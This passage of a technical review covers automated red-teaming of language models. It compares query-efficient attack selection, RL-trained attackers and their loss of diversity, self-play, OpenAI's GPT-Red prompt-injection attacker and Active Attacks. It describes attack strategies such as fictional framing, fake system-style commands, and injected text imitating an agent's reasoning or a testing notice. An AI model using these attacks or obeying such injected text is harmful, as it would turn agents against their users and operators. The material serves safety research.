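A tester can also save queries by choosing more carefully which messages to send. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, a different group from the one behind the GFlowNet attacker, start with a large pool of ready-made messages. They send the target a random sample and have the judge score the replies. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of each untested message from its embedding and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Each message u gets the value

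L(u) = f(u) − λ × Self-BLEU(u and the successes so far)

where f(u) is the judge's score for the reply and λ is the weight on variety. The program sends the messages with the highest *expected improvement*, the average amount by which L(u) would exceed a reference value set by earlier results. This favours messages that will probably succeed and those whose outcome is very uncertain. The new results go into the model, and the cycle repeats. A second version also replaces individual words in the chosen messages. Both versions learn from stored results, as an attacker with a replay buffer does, but they fit a small model that takes far less data to train than a language model.

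In one test, each method sent 20,000 messages to BlenderBot-3B, an early open chatbot, using a pool of a million messages written by a language model. Lower Self-BLEU means more varied wording:

| Method | Success rate | Successes | Self-BLEU | Extra queries beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages from the pool | 0.8% | 160 | 51.6 | none |
| Language model tuned on the pool's successes | 12.0% | 2,400 | 58.9 | 1,000,000 |
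| Bayesian selection | 10.3% | 2,060 | 50.8 | none |
| Bayesian selection with word changes | 39.1% | 7,820 | 48.6 | none |

Bayesian selection with word changes needed 2.6 queries per success, compared with 125 for random selection. The tuned language model appears to need about eight, but it learned from successes found by first querying the target with the entire pool. Even if the roughly 8,000 successes in the pool are counted as its own, it used about 98 queries per success.

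The method also did well with smaller budgets. With 5,000 queries to each of two chatbots based on GPT-3.5, the version that changes words succeeded 83% and 64% of the time, compared with 36% and 11% for random messages. However, judge calls can grow much faster than queries. Another version first scores how offensive every message in the pool is, which raises the success rate on BlenderBot from 39.1% to 41.2% but requires a million more classifier calls. Changing a few words rarely changes a message's strategy, so the variety of strategies depends mostly on the pool.

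*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a fixed library of 30 published attacks. For each harmful request, a scheduler decides which attacks to try first and stops after a success or five failures. The simplest scheduler ranks attacks by their past success rates. Another uses *Thompson sampling*, which tallies each attack's successes and failures, draws a plausible success rate from each tally, and tries the attacks with the highest draws. Draws vary widely for attacks with few trials, so the scheduler occasionally tests them. The other two schedulers ask a language model to rank the attacks for each request, one with feedback from earlier requests and one without.

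The results for GPT-5.2 show how much the schedulers depend on earlier testing:

| Scheduler | Success within five attempts | Average attempts | Attack tokens | Scheduler tokens | Success without past rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 77.0% | 2.60 | 3,535 | 0 | 19.0% |
| Past rates and language model | 79.0% | 2.50 | 3,357 | 11,885 | 55.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 2.53 | 2,426 | 0 | 64.0% |
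| Language model and feedback | 79.8% | 2.40 | 2,446 | 11,885 | 61.0% |

The average of 2.6 attempts excludes the 1,500 or more attempts needed to measure past success rates by trying the library on 50 other requests. Without these rates, the simplest scheduler picks attacks at random and succeeds on only 19% of requests. Thompson sampling recovers most of the lost performance by learning during the test.

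The best scheduler also depends on whether the priority is saving attempts or tokens. Compared with Thompson sampling, the language model with feedback saves about one attempt per eight requests but uses nearly 12,000 more input and output tokens per request. About 90% of its input tokens come from a cache and are therefore cheaper.

Past rates go out of date, like the rewards in a replay buffer. When the researchers placed LlamaGuard, a safety filter, in front of GPT-5.2, the attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten. The scheduler that relied only on past rates then succeeded on 19% of requests, while the language model with feedback succeeded on 35%.

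Neither study included an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear at what budget training starts to outperform careful selection. Selecting from a library of 30 attacks can't reveal a weakness that none of them exploits.

### When training pays for itself

Training costs many queries at the start and saves some on every later success. If training takes T queries, and the average number of attempts per success falls from a₀ to a₁, the two approaches have used equally many queries after

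n = T / (a₀ − a₁)

successes. Nellessen and Kachman report that training cut the average number of attempts before a first success from 52.3 to 1.3. At the training cost of one of Tava's runs, the break-even point is 36,864 / 51, or about 723 successes. A tester who wants 100 successes would use 5,230 queries without training and almost 37,000 with it. For 5,000 successes, the totals are about 261,500 and 43,400.

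This example combines figures from different studies with different attackers and targets, so it illustrates the calculation and doesn't estimate any real attacker's break-even point. With Nellessen and Kachman's own 117,760 training conversations, the point moves to about 2,300 successes. It moves much further when the attacker faces a model it didn't train on:

| Target | Attempts, untrained | Attempts, trained | Break-even, T = 36,864 | Break-even, T = 117,760 |
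|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (used in training) | 52.3 | 1.3 | 723 | 2,300 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30.1 | 2.0 | 1,300 | 4,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.1 | 6.4 | 6,500 | 20,700 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 46.3 | 65.8 | never | never |

All the training queries went to Qwen, which the researchers ran on their own hardware. A tester who pays only for queries to Gemini could exclude the training queries from the budget, and training would then save queries from the first success onward.

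The attempt counts are biased because they cover only tasks that an attacker solved at least once in 100 tries. Nellessen and Kachman also tested the untrained attacker with a plainer prompt, and its success rate on Qwen fell from 1.7% to 0.5%. Yet its average number of attempts improved from 52.3 to 41.5, because the average excluded tasks it never solved. Dividing all attempts by all successes avoids this problem and gives about 59 attempts per success for the first prompt and 200 for the plainer one. The researchers also chose test tasks that an untrained attacker nearly always failed, which makes the benefit of training look larger than it would on easier tasks.

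The formula understates the value of training because it counts the training queries but not the successful attacks they produce. Tava's attackers succeeded 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2% of the time during training, so each run produced between 6,400 and 12,300 successful attacks. Success rates in the first three updates were typically about 4%. At that rate, 36,864 attempts without training would have produced about 1,500 successes. By this count, training had already yielded a net gain in successful attacks before it ended.

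Counting distinct strategies could reverse that conclusion. Nellessen and Kachman's attacker settled on variants of one approach, short commands phrased like system instructions, instead of the elaborate persuasion they had expected. A developer would probably learn little from its 723rd success that the first few had not shown. If an untrained attacker finds a new strategy once in every thousand attempts and the trained one has stopped finding any, more attempts widen the untrained attacker's lead.

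### What a failed search proves

When a search finds no successful attacks, the target may be safe, or the search may have been too small or of the wrong kind. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested whether text planted in web pages could make browser agents follow an attacker's instructions. One experiment added random token strings to hand-written attacks and altered them between tries. It used five queries for each of ten cases on both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none of the 50 queries to either model succeeded.

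When n independent attempts all fail, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 50 independent attempts, the limit is 7%. However, the five queries in each case shared a task and a base attack, so they weren't independent. If each of the ten cases counts as one attempt, the limit is 31%. Getting it below 1% would take about 370 independent attempts, and below 0.1% about 3,700.

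These limits apply only to the kind of attack that Saban tried. Nellessen and Kachman's untrained attacker succeeded in 1.7% of attempts on its hardest tasks, while their trained attacker succeeded in 67% of attempts on the same tasks. At the untrained attacker's rate, five attempts would all fail 92% of the time, and 50 would all fail 42% of the time. A trained attacker can therefore often succeed against a target that has withstood 50 weak attacks.

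Saban's search also had no chance to improve, because it kept a change only if the reward rose, and every reward was zero. GRPO likewise has nothing to learn from in a group where every attack fails. Saban calls the result a floor for attackers of this family and notes that it doesn't limit what a trained attacker or a larger budget could achieve. The same models were less resistant in a separate test on coding tasks, where hand-written attacks hidden in instruction files succeeded up to 100% of the time against the Claude model and up to 79% against the GPT model.

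*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios, shows how a small budget can hide weaknesses. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when only the attacker's first message counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when the attacker could read the replies and try again for up to 15 rounds. A search that finds no weaknesses is informative if, with the same budget, it finds them in a comparable target known to have them. The shop's developers could plant a flaw in a copy of the refund bot and check whether five queries per case are enough to find it.

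### The comparison that would settle efficiency claims

The most useful evidence would be a curve of distinct successful strategies against queries to the target. The horizontal axis should count every answer from the target, including repeated replies and answers to test attacks and tuning runs. The vertical axis should count all strategies found so far in the full attack log, because the final attacker may no longer produce some of them. A strategy should count only after it has worked again on fresh queries and a judge not used in training has confirmed it.

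The closest evidence is a plot by Lee, Lee and colleagues of cumulative successes against queries. It shows how quickly each method finds successes, but doesn't distinguish a method that repeats one strategy from one that keeps finding new ones.

A curve of strategies found against queries used is better than a single total because the best method may change with the budget. On the refund bot, for example, an untrained model might find three strategies in its first 1,000 queries while a GRPO attacker finds one. The GRPO attacker might reach four by 10,000 queries and then find no more, while an attacker with a replay buffer might start more slowly but reach seven by 40,000. Someone with 1,000 queries should then choose a different method from someone with 40,000, and a table of final success rates would not help either of them choose.

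Each method also needs several runs with different random seeds. Tava's three runs differed only in their seed, but their success rates during training differed by a factor of almost two. Plotting every run would show whether one method's lead is larger than this variation.

The same plot could test whether to divide a budget among several attackers. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best one alone. If each had the same budget, the group used three times as many queries, so a fair comparison would give the best attacker three times its original budget.

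## Records of diversity during attacker training

Studies that track an attacker across training updates can show when its attacks became less varied and can test explanations for the change. In the most detailed of these studies, Tava found that GRPO attackers produced less varied attacks over time whether or not the target was also learning. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many targets at a far larger scale and reports that its attacks were varied, but it bases this on reading them and has published no measurements.

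### Co-training in AdvGRPO

In June 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published AdvGRPO, a method that uses GRPO to train an attacker and its target together. The attacker first trains alone against a fixed target. Without this head start, the target soon dominates, because refusing weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. The two models then take turns, each training for ten steps while the other stays unchanged. The attacker earns a reward when the target gives a harmful answer, and the target earns one for handling attacks safely and answering harmless requests helpfully.

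The researchers saw the attacker's token entropy fall steadily during training and tried two ways to stop it. They trained three attackers for 200 steps each, with GPT-4.1 as a fixed target. The first used neither method, the second used an entropy bonus modelled on PISmith's, and the third used OPEFO, which rescales each token's contribution to the update to keep total entropy level.

The entropy bonus applied only to the first five tokens of each attack, where the researchers expected the attacker to commit to a strategy. It was hard to tune, since a maximum strength of 0.10 kept entropy moderate but 0.15 made it explode and turned the attacks into incoherent text. At 0.10, the bonus raised diversity scores slightly, but the added variety was superficial and the success rate fell by about ten percentage points. OPEFO kept entropy stable without a similar drop in success rate, which stayed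 at 84%. However, embedding distance remained at 0.30, the same as without protection, and almost every sampled attack was still framed as research for a thriller or crime novel.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward causes the collapse, because it favours whatever framing works reliably and does not reward trying others. Their own reward may have added to the problem, since part of it measured how closely each message followed the strategy in the attacker's instructions, and they did not vary those instructions during training.

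The experiment provides little direct evidence about co-training, since all three attackers faced a fixed target. It also has no untrained attacker for comparison, so it doesn't show how much variety each attacker lost. The co-trained target provides indirect evidence. Its failure rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks shared online. The researchers suggest that the target had trained on too narrow a range of attacks to resist unfamiliar ones.

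### Tava's replication in three runs

In November 2026, Tava set out to reproduce the loss of diversity under co-training and to measure it after every update. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, rewarded only for successful attacks, and the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini-instruct. After every two attacker updates, the target trained on up to 64 successful attacks with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. The preferred answer was a short refusal and the rejected one was the harmful reply. The target also trained on up to 32 other pairs to keep it answering harmless requests.

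After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 test goals. Tava measured attack diversity retention (ADR), the share of the untrained attacker's embedding spread that remained. Before training began, Tava decided what would count as a reduction: the whole 95% confidence interval for ADR had to lie below 0.75 while the attacker remained clearly more successful than before training. The three planned checks gave these results:

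| Check | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR after 24 updates, pairs of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Goals where the first attack succeeded, after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at the last check, although Run 1 missed it by only 0.004 after 16 updates. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the intervals at the last check stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75. The attacks had therefore become more alike for reasons other than length, but the loss of diversity may have been less than a quarter.

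In two of the runs, diversity rose before it fell. Run 1 reached an ADR of 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, while Run 2 reached 1.66 after two. A tester who stopped at that stage would have concluded that training makes attacks more varied.

The final figures are less certain than they look because Tava decided to stop the experiment after seeing the results for update 22, when the intervals in all three runs were below 0.75. ADR also fluctuated, and in Run 1 it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18. However, ADR fell to 0.55 by update 24 in a later run with the same set-up, so the decline was probably not an artefact of the stopping point.

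The three runs differ more in their strategy labels than in ADR. Across the runs, hypothetical framing grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, while format transformation, which asks for the content as a translation, list or piece of code, shrank from 53% to 16%. At the final update, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in Run 1 but only 32% in Run 3, where three other families made up 17% to 30% each. By these labels, only Run 1 clearly looks like mode collapse. Run 3 lost as much embedding spread as Run 1 while still using four families of attack, so its low ADR reflects attacks that had become more alike in other ways, perhaps within each family.

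### A frozen target and a slower attacker

Tava's second study looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time. Three attackers started from the same model with the same random seed and the same 96 training goals. One faced a target that trained alongside it, as before. Another faced a frozen target that never trained. The third faced a training target but learned at half the usual rate. Tava scored all the test attacks against the untrained target, so that the success rates are comparable:

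| Measure | Co-trained target | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful test attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful test attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| ADR after 24 updates, adjusted for length | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

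The attacker with the frozen target narrowed first, but by update 24 the attacker with the co-trained target had narrowed almost as much. Tava concludes that training the target delayed the narrowing by about six updates but did not prevent it. Halving the learning rate delayed the narrowing further, partly because that attacker learned more slowly overall.

The length of the delay is doubtful because it rests on one co-trained run that happened to stay varied for longer than usual. In the first study, the ADR of three attackers with co-trained targets fell below 0.75 after 12, 10 and 11 updates, hardly later than that of the attacker with the frozen target. After 12 updates, their ADR was between 0.70 and 0.76. The frozen-target attacker had narrowed further by then, to 0.496, but this gap is much smaller than the one between 0.891 and 0.496.

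The frozen-target and co-trained runs had identical settings for the first two updates, because the co-trained target began training only after that. Yet the first update moved the attacker unusually far in the frozen-target run, to a KL divergence of 192 from the reference model, compared with 2.2 in the co-trained run. By the second update, the two ADR values already differed by 0.16. Some of the later gap may therefore have come from chance events before the targets differed.

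### Six candidate causes

Tava listed six ways in which the training loop could make attacks less varied, and compared the records with what each would predict:

| Candidate cause | How it would narrow the attacks | Tava's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the target | The target learns to refuse earlier attacks, so fewer kinds still work | Changes the timing but is not required |
| Unequal success rates | Some attacks work more often than others, even on a fixed target | Present in every run, source unknown |
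| The reward | Training makes successful attacks more common, so the next batch contains more of them | Fits all the records but has no direct test |
| Selection of training examples | The attacks chosen for each update over-represent some kinds | Ruled out |
| Very large updates | A few big changes push the attacker into a narrow range of outputs | Ruled out as the main cause |
| Measurement | The score falls because attacks get longer, without a change in strategy | Explains part of the decline |

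Example selection is the easiest explanation to dismiss. Each update used at most 512 attacks, chosen at random from the roughly 1,170 to 1,490 that carried a training signal. The diversity of the chosen attacks was within 2% of the full set's, and in the three earlier runs their mix of strategy families differed from the full set's by only 1.6 percentage points on average.

Large updates can't be the main cause either. The attacker with the halved learning rate had no large updates among its first 19, and it still lost almost 30% of its spread by the end. The frozen-target attacker kept narrowing from update 3 to update 12, when all its updates were small, though its two very large early updates could have contributed to the narrowing.

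Measurement accounts for a larger share of the decline. Attacks in the three runs grew to between 1.4 and 1.9 times their original length. Adjusting for length removes about half of the decline in the half-rate run but only a tenth in the frozen-target run. These adjusted figures are rough because most pairs of attacks from late in training fall in the longest length band.

The attacker lost variety even when its target was frozen, which is evidence against target training as the cause. Tava also checked whether the target was learning to refuse old attacks. For each new attack, a program found the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous update. During the first 12 updates, new attacks succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often if that earlier attack had worked than if it had failed. This advantage did not shrink after target training in the co-trained run, as it should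 have if the target had just learned to refuse such attacks. It was 14 points after target training and 13 points otherwise.

That result reflects the target as much as the attacker. By the last few updates, 57% to 65% of training attacks succeeded against the current version of the co-trained target, about the same rate as against the frozen target. The co-trained target had learned to prefer refusals on the pairs it trained on, but each round of training lasted only about 12 optimizer steps. The experiment therefore tests a target that changes without becoming much harder to attack. Tava notes that more extensive training could give a different result.

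### How one opening took over

The remaining two causes would work together, with unequal success rates determining which attacks the reward makes more common. Successful attacks were closer together than the full set at all 72 updates in the three earlier runs, so every update rewarded a narrower group of attacks than the attacker was producing. The 72 comparisons aren't independent, because they come from only three runs, and as few as five goals had enough successes to compare in the earliest updates. But the same gap appeared from the first update in all three runs of the second study.

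The attacks' first four words provide the clearest record of diversity. In the co-trained run, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks between updates 7 and 11, and in 83% to 88% between updates 21 and 24. The average distance between attacks on different goals also fell by about 40%, so the attacker was using much the same pattern whatever the goal.

The opening took over with only a modest lead in success rate. Late in the co-trained run, attacks that used it succeeded 62% of the time and other attacks 52%. GRPO's group-relative scoring explains how a ten-point gap can be enough. If 85% of a group's attacks use the opening, the group's average success rate is 60.5%. The other attacks fall below that average and receive a mean advantage of about −0.17, while those with the opening receive about +0.03. Tava's records closely match this calculation. Between updates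 17 and 21, attacks with the opening had a mean advantage near zero and the rest had −0.12 to −0.18, so training was suppressing attacks that still worked about half the time.

The objective itself also makes the alternatives rare. If the reference model is equally likely to write two messages, then at Tava's KL penalty of β = 0.005, the optimal attacker writes one that succeeds 62% of the time about 500 million times as often as one that succeeds 52% of the time. Trajectory balance has the same optimum, so switching to it and adding a replay buffer would probably only delay the loss of these alternatives. However, the buffer would still contain attacks the attacker no longer writes, which a developer could use for other purposes, such as training the target.

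A weak penalty may not be the whole explanation. Bullwinkel and colleagues set theirs to 0.1, twenty times as high, and their attacker still settled on fictional framings. The two figures are hard to compare because the rewards have different scales.

### What Tava's records leave unsettled

Tava did not measure whether an update made successful attacks more likely, which would require comparing the probability of the same fixed attacks before and after the update. The available indirect evidence is weak. In the three earlier runs, strategy families over-represented among successes in one update grew only slightly, if at all, in the next, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. The correlations were higher in the second study, at 0.30 to 0.65, but each came from a single run.

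The cause of the unequal success rates is also unknown. The dominant opening may exploit a weakness in the target, or the judge may be more likely to label its results harmful. Only one judge scored the attacks, and nobody checked its verdicts by hand. If the judge's bias explains the difference, the attacker was learning to exploit that bias, and might have learned a different strategy, or several, with another judge. The embedding distances also all come from one encoder.

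Each condition had only one run, so chance could account for some of the differences between conditions. Tava planned the comparisons at update 12 in advance but decided to extend the runs to update 24 after seeing those results, so the later figures are exploratory. All the attackers were trained on-policy, without a diversity reward. The studies therefore show that this kind of training narrows attacks, but they did not test either of the main proposed remedies.

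Tava suggests adding a reward for differences between attacks and checking whether ADR rises at the same success rate. *DACE* (2026) uses a reward of this kind. It starts from the premise that attackers trained with their targets collapse onto a few high-reward strategies while the targets forget how to resist earlier attacks. It therefore rewards the attacker for diversity across a predefined list of strategies, and replays old attacks to the target so that it keeps its resistance to them.

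### Self-play against an improving target

If the target learns quickly, the attacker's reward could start to favour different attacks. Once the refund bot ignores claims of a manager's approval, an attacker that depends on them gets no reward until it finds another approach. Yun and colleagues retrain their target periodically for this reason. Other researchers alternate more closely between training the two models. *MAGIC* (2026) applies GRPO to a separate attacker and target in turn, and *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains an attacker to write whole tasks, including false tool descriptions and search results, for a tool-using agent.

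The best measurements of diversity are in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). In their method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and target and learns from both roles with an on-policy algorithm related to PPO. The model reasons before each move, but its opponent sees only the final message. The researchers compared the self-play attacker with one trained against a fixed target, and tracked the diversity of both over three runs.

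The attacker with the fixed target became steadily less diverse, while the self-play attacker stayed diverse. GPT-4o sorted the attacks using a list of 35 tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the fixed-target attacker's attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacker's. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 for the fixed target and 4.6 for self-play.

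This is stronger evidence about strategies than embedding distance would be, and it seems to contradict Tava's finding that the two kinds of attacker end up equally narrow. The strength of the target probably explains much of the difference. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined as the target improved, so old attacks stopped earning reward, whereas the attacks in Tava's co-trained run kept working.

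The lower success rate also complicates the comparison, but the self-play attacker had moved away from its starting point. Its attacks were harder for the original model to predict, with a perplexity of 24.7 compared with 8.6 for the fixed-target attacker's.

An adapting target alone wasn't sufficient. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning but kept everything else about self-play, diversity was the lowest of the three conditions, below even the attacker with the fixed target. Their result therefore depends on both a learning opponent and an attacker that plans before it writes.

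### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red applies the same approach on a much larger scale. It attacks AI agents mainly through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computing power as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

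Each training episode begins with a scenario, such as an agent searching the web for a user, and a choice of target model. The program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the agent leak private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target and revises it based on the result. If the final version breaks the scenario's rules, automatic checks reject it and GPT-Red gets no reward. Otherwise, the program inserts the attack and lets the target continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Both models then learn from the episode.

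The scenarios cover web searches, email, calendars, coding projects and images, and the targets include many models. OpenAI lists diversity among its aims and says a strong attacker "should not collapse to a single style of attack", even for the same goal in the same environment. The reward it describes for prompt injection has no diversity term, so any variety has to come from the rest of the set-up.

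OpenAI gives several kinds of evidence that it achieved this aim. In preliminary runs with a single target, attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Attackers were also more prone to collapse when the target was not updated during training. OpenAI says that adding more targets helped, but it reports no diversity scores for any of these runs.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine frozen models and then tried the attacks that had worked on each model against the other eight. Many failed to transfer. This suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each model, although an attacker could do that with a single strategy per model.

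OpenAI found strong diversity across the final model's attempts, even within one environment, based on "qualitative inspection". It doesn't say how many attacks people read or how they decided whether two attacks differed, and it gives no comparison with GPT-5.5 before training.

OpenAI also publishes eight attacks that it describes as random examples. At least three contain text that imitates the target's own reasoning, to make the target treat the attacker's instructions as its own plan. Others are disguised as a notice from a testing system or a missing set-up step in a software project. The strategies differ, but each example has a different goal, so they can't show whether GPT-Red varies its approach to the same goal.

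### Successes against attacker tokens

OpenAI also tracked how many tasks GPT-Red solved as it used more tokens. In each of ten tasks, the attacker had to make a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini leak data. It could choose which task to work on next and carry lessons from one to another. OpenAI did three runs with GPT-Red and three with GPT-5.5 without the special training. The two progressed at a similar rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

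The curve shows the token budget at which GPT-Red pulls ahead, but it doesn't measure sample efficiency in queries. An attacker that writes long plans and rarely queries the target can use as many tokens as one that sends many short attempts. The curve also leaves out the very large amount of compute used to train GPT-Red.

Progress on the tasks doesn't measure diversity either. An attacker could solve all ten tasks with one strategy, especially if it can reuse what worked on the previous task. GPT-Red's progress on the harder tasks could equally have come from a wider range of strategies or from a single better one.

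### Could scale, environments or targets explain the difference?

OpenAI's impression and Tava's measurements may not conflict. An attacker that has lost half its embedding spread can still look varied to someone reading its attacks, particularly if it started with a wide range of them. GPT-5.5 presumably started with a wider range than Qwen2.5-14B. Nobody has published an ADR or a count of strategies for GPT-Red during training. If it did stay more varied than Tava's attackers, three features of its training could explain why.

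Scale alone is an unlikely explanation, because more training on a reward for success should bring an attacker closer to the optimum, which is narrow whenever one attack works better than the rest. A more capable model could still help by reading the target's response, recognising that an approach has failed and trying a different one within the same episode. In OpenAI's tests with an untrained attacker, revising attacks this way succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts. Self-RedTeam's dependence on private reasoning also suggests that planning matters.

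Varied environments would prevent the most obvious repetition, because no single wording suits an email, a code file and an image of a receipt. Tava's attackers wrote single messages for 96 goals from one prompt template, so they could use the same opening for all of them. But a strategy can carry over more easily than its wording. For example, text that imitates the target's reasoning appears in GPT-Red's attacks on several quite different tasks. Varied environments therefore explain variety between scenarios better than variety within a single scenario.

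Training against multiple targets changes the reward most directly. Suppose the shop runs two versions of the refund bot. On the first, claiming approval works 90% of the time. On the second, only pleading hardship works, and it succeeds half the time. An attacker that always claims approval succeeds 45% of the time on average, while one that finds out which bot it faces and picks the better attack succeeds 70% of the time. A reward for success alone therefore now favours keeping both strategies. This fits OpenAI's report that single-target runs collapsed and that attacks often failed to transfer. But each bot still has a single best attack, so this gives no reason to expect varied attacks on the same target.

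A single target that keeps learning may instead produce variety over time. The attacker drops each strategy as the target learns to resist it, so the log of the whole run looks diverse even if every version of the attacker is narrow. In a controlled self-play run, OpenAI found that later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the target, including the oldest. The attacker had therefore kept the strategies that worked on early targets or found others that did, though this doesn't show how many strategies it had.

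OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations using saved versions of GPT-Red from different points in training, which it may already have. It could have each version write several attacks for the same goals against the same fixed target, then count the distinct strategies that succeed. It could also repeat the training on a smaller scale with one target, several frozen targets, and several learning targets, using the same number of queries in each case. Comparing these runs would show whether the variety comes from the number of targets or from their adaptation.

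## Tests of the attacks as training data for the target

Developers can also judge a set of attacks by how well training on it protects the target. They train a copy of the target on the attacks, usually paired with refusals, and then attack the copy with methods that were not used in its training, as Lee, Kim and colleagues did with Gemma-2b-it. The *defence rate* is the share of these test attacks that the copy resists.

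This test measures useful coverage without a text-similarity score, since the target learns very little from many rewordings of one attack. The defence rate can still mislead, because a target that refuses every message scores 100%, so the developers also have to check that it still does its job. The rate also depends on the training method and on which attacks the developers hold back for the test.

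A comparison therefore has to change the attacks and keep the rest of the training the same. OpenAI's production models don't allow such a comparison. OpenAI has trained every production model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's benchmark of direct prompt injections, where the user writes the attack. But the two models are four months apart and probably differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red's share of the improvement is unknown.

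### Active Attacks: retraining the target during the search

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues trained the target as part of the search for attacks. In their method, Active Attacks, an attacker first trains for 1,000 updates, and the program saves every attack that the judge scores above a threshold. The target then writes a refusal to each saved attack, and the program fine-tunes the target on these pairs. Attacks like the saved ones stop earning a reward, so the attacker has to find different kinds. The program also resets the attacker to its state before reinforcement learning and empties the replay buffer. Each attacker can therefore collapse while the full set of saved attacks stays varied.

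A full run has 5,000 updates and four rounds of target training, so it uses five attackers in succession. Another attacker then learns, through supervised training, to imitate the attacks saved from every round. The final safety training uses 1,024 messages from this last attacker, so the target learns from all the rounds at once.

In the main comparison, Yun and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as the attacker, four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 as the judge. They gave every reinforcement-learning method the same number of reward queries. They trained a copy of each target on each method's attacks and tested every copy against attacks from every method. The table gives defence rates in per cent, averaged over the four targets and three runs:

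| Source of the training attacks | Against REINFORCE | Against PPO | Against GFlowNet | Against Active Attacks | Average over six attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 7.85 | 18.48 | 3.45 | 11.25 | 39.59 |
| REINFORCE | 99.98 | 82.96 | 62.85 | 45.04 | 81.48 |
| PPO with novelty reward | 86.56 | 100.00 | 60.83 | 51.47 | 82.86 |
| GFlowNet | 93.39 | 83.56 | 97.89 | 71.86 | 91.00 |
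| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 100.00 | 99.28 | 99.76 | 99.56 | 99.71 |

The averages in the last column understate the differences between the methods. They include attacks from the same source as the training data, as well as two weak attackers, omitted from the other columns, whose messages the targets resisted 98% of the time even without safety training. The columns for outside attackers are more informative. Against GFlowNet attacks, for example, targets trained on messages from either on-policy attacker had a defence rate of just over 60%, compared with almost 100% for targets trained with Active Attacks.

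Several things could explain why plain GFlowNet data did better than on-policy data. The GFlowNet attacks came from the two-stage procedure of Lee, Kim and colleagues, which draws on the log of the whole run, while the REINFORCE and PPO attacks came directly from the trained attackers, whose output had already become less varied. Some PPO runs also failed. The untrained Gemma target had an average defence rate of 33% against PPO's attacks, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Three runs would produce these figures if two attackers nearly always succeeded and the third never did.

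The last two rows differ in fewer ways, because both methods use the GFlowNet loss and the supervised stage. The improvement from 91.00 to 99.71 must come from retraining the target, resetting the attacker or both. None of the paper's ablations resets the attacker without retraining the target, so resetting alone may explain part of the improvement. Independent runs of RL-Hammer also converged on different strategies without any change to the target.

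Retraining the target took 1 hour and 18 minutes, which added about 6% to the 22.5 hours of attacker training. The reward query counts are equal, but they exclude the refusals the target writes, which are also answers from the target. The method also requires access to the target's weights, which outside testers seldom have.

Active Attacks also works with on-policy learning. Yun and colleagues added it to REINFORCE and to PPO with the novelty reward, and in both cases the attacker trained with Active Attacks beat the one trained without it when each attacked a target trained on the other's attacks. With the GFlowNet attacker, diversity across categories of harm rose over the first five rounds and then levelled off.

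### The "400 times" figure

In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Yun and colleagues describe an improvement in cross-attack success "from 0.07% to 31.28%", a gain of more than 400 times. The two percentages measure different attacks against different defended targets, so they don't show a 400-fold rise in any single success rate. The new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a Qwen target trained on GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a Qwen target trained on the new method's attacks.

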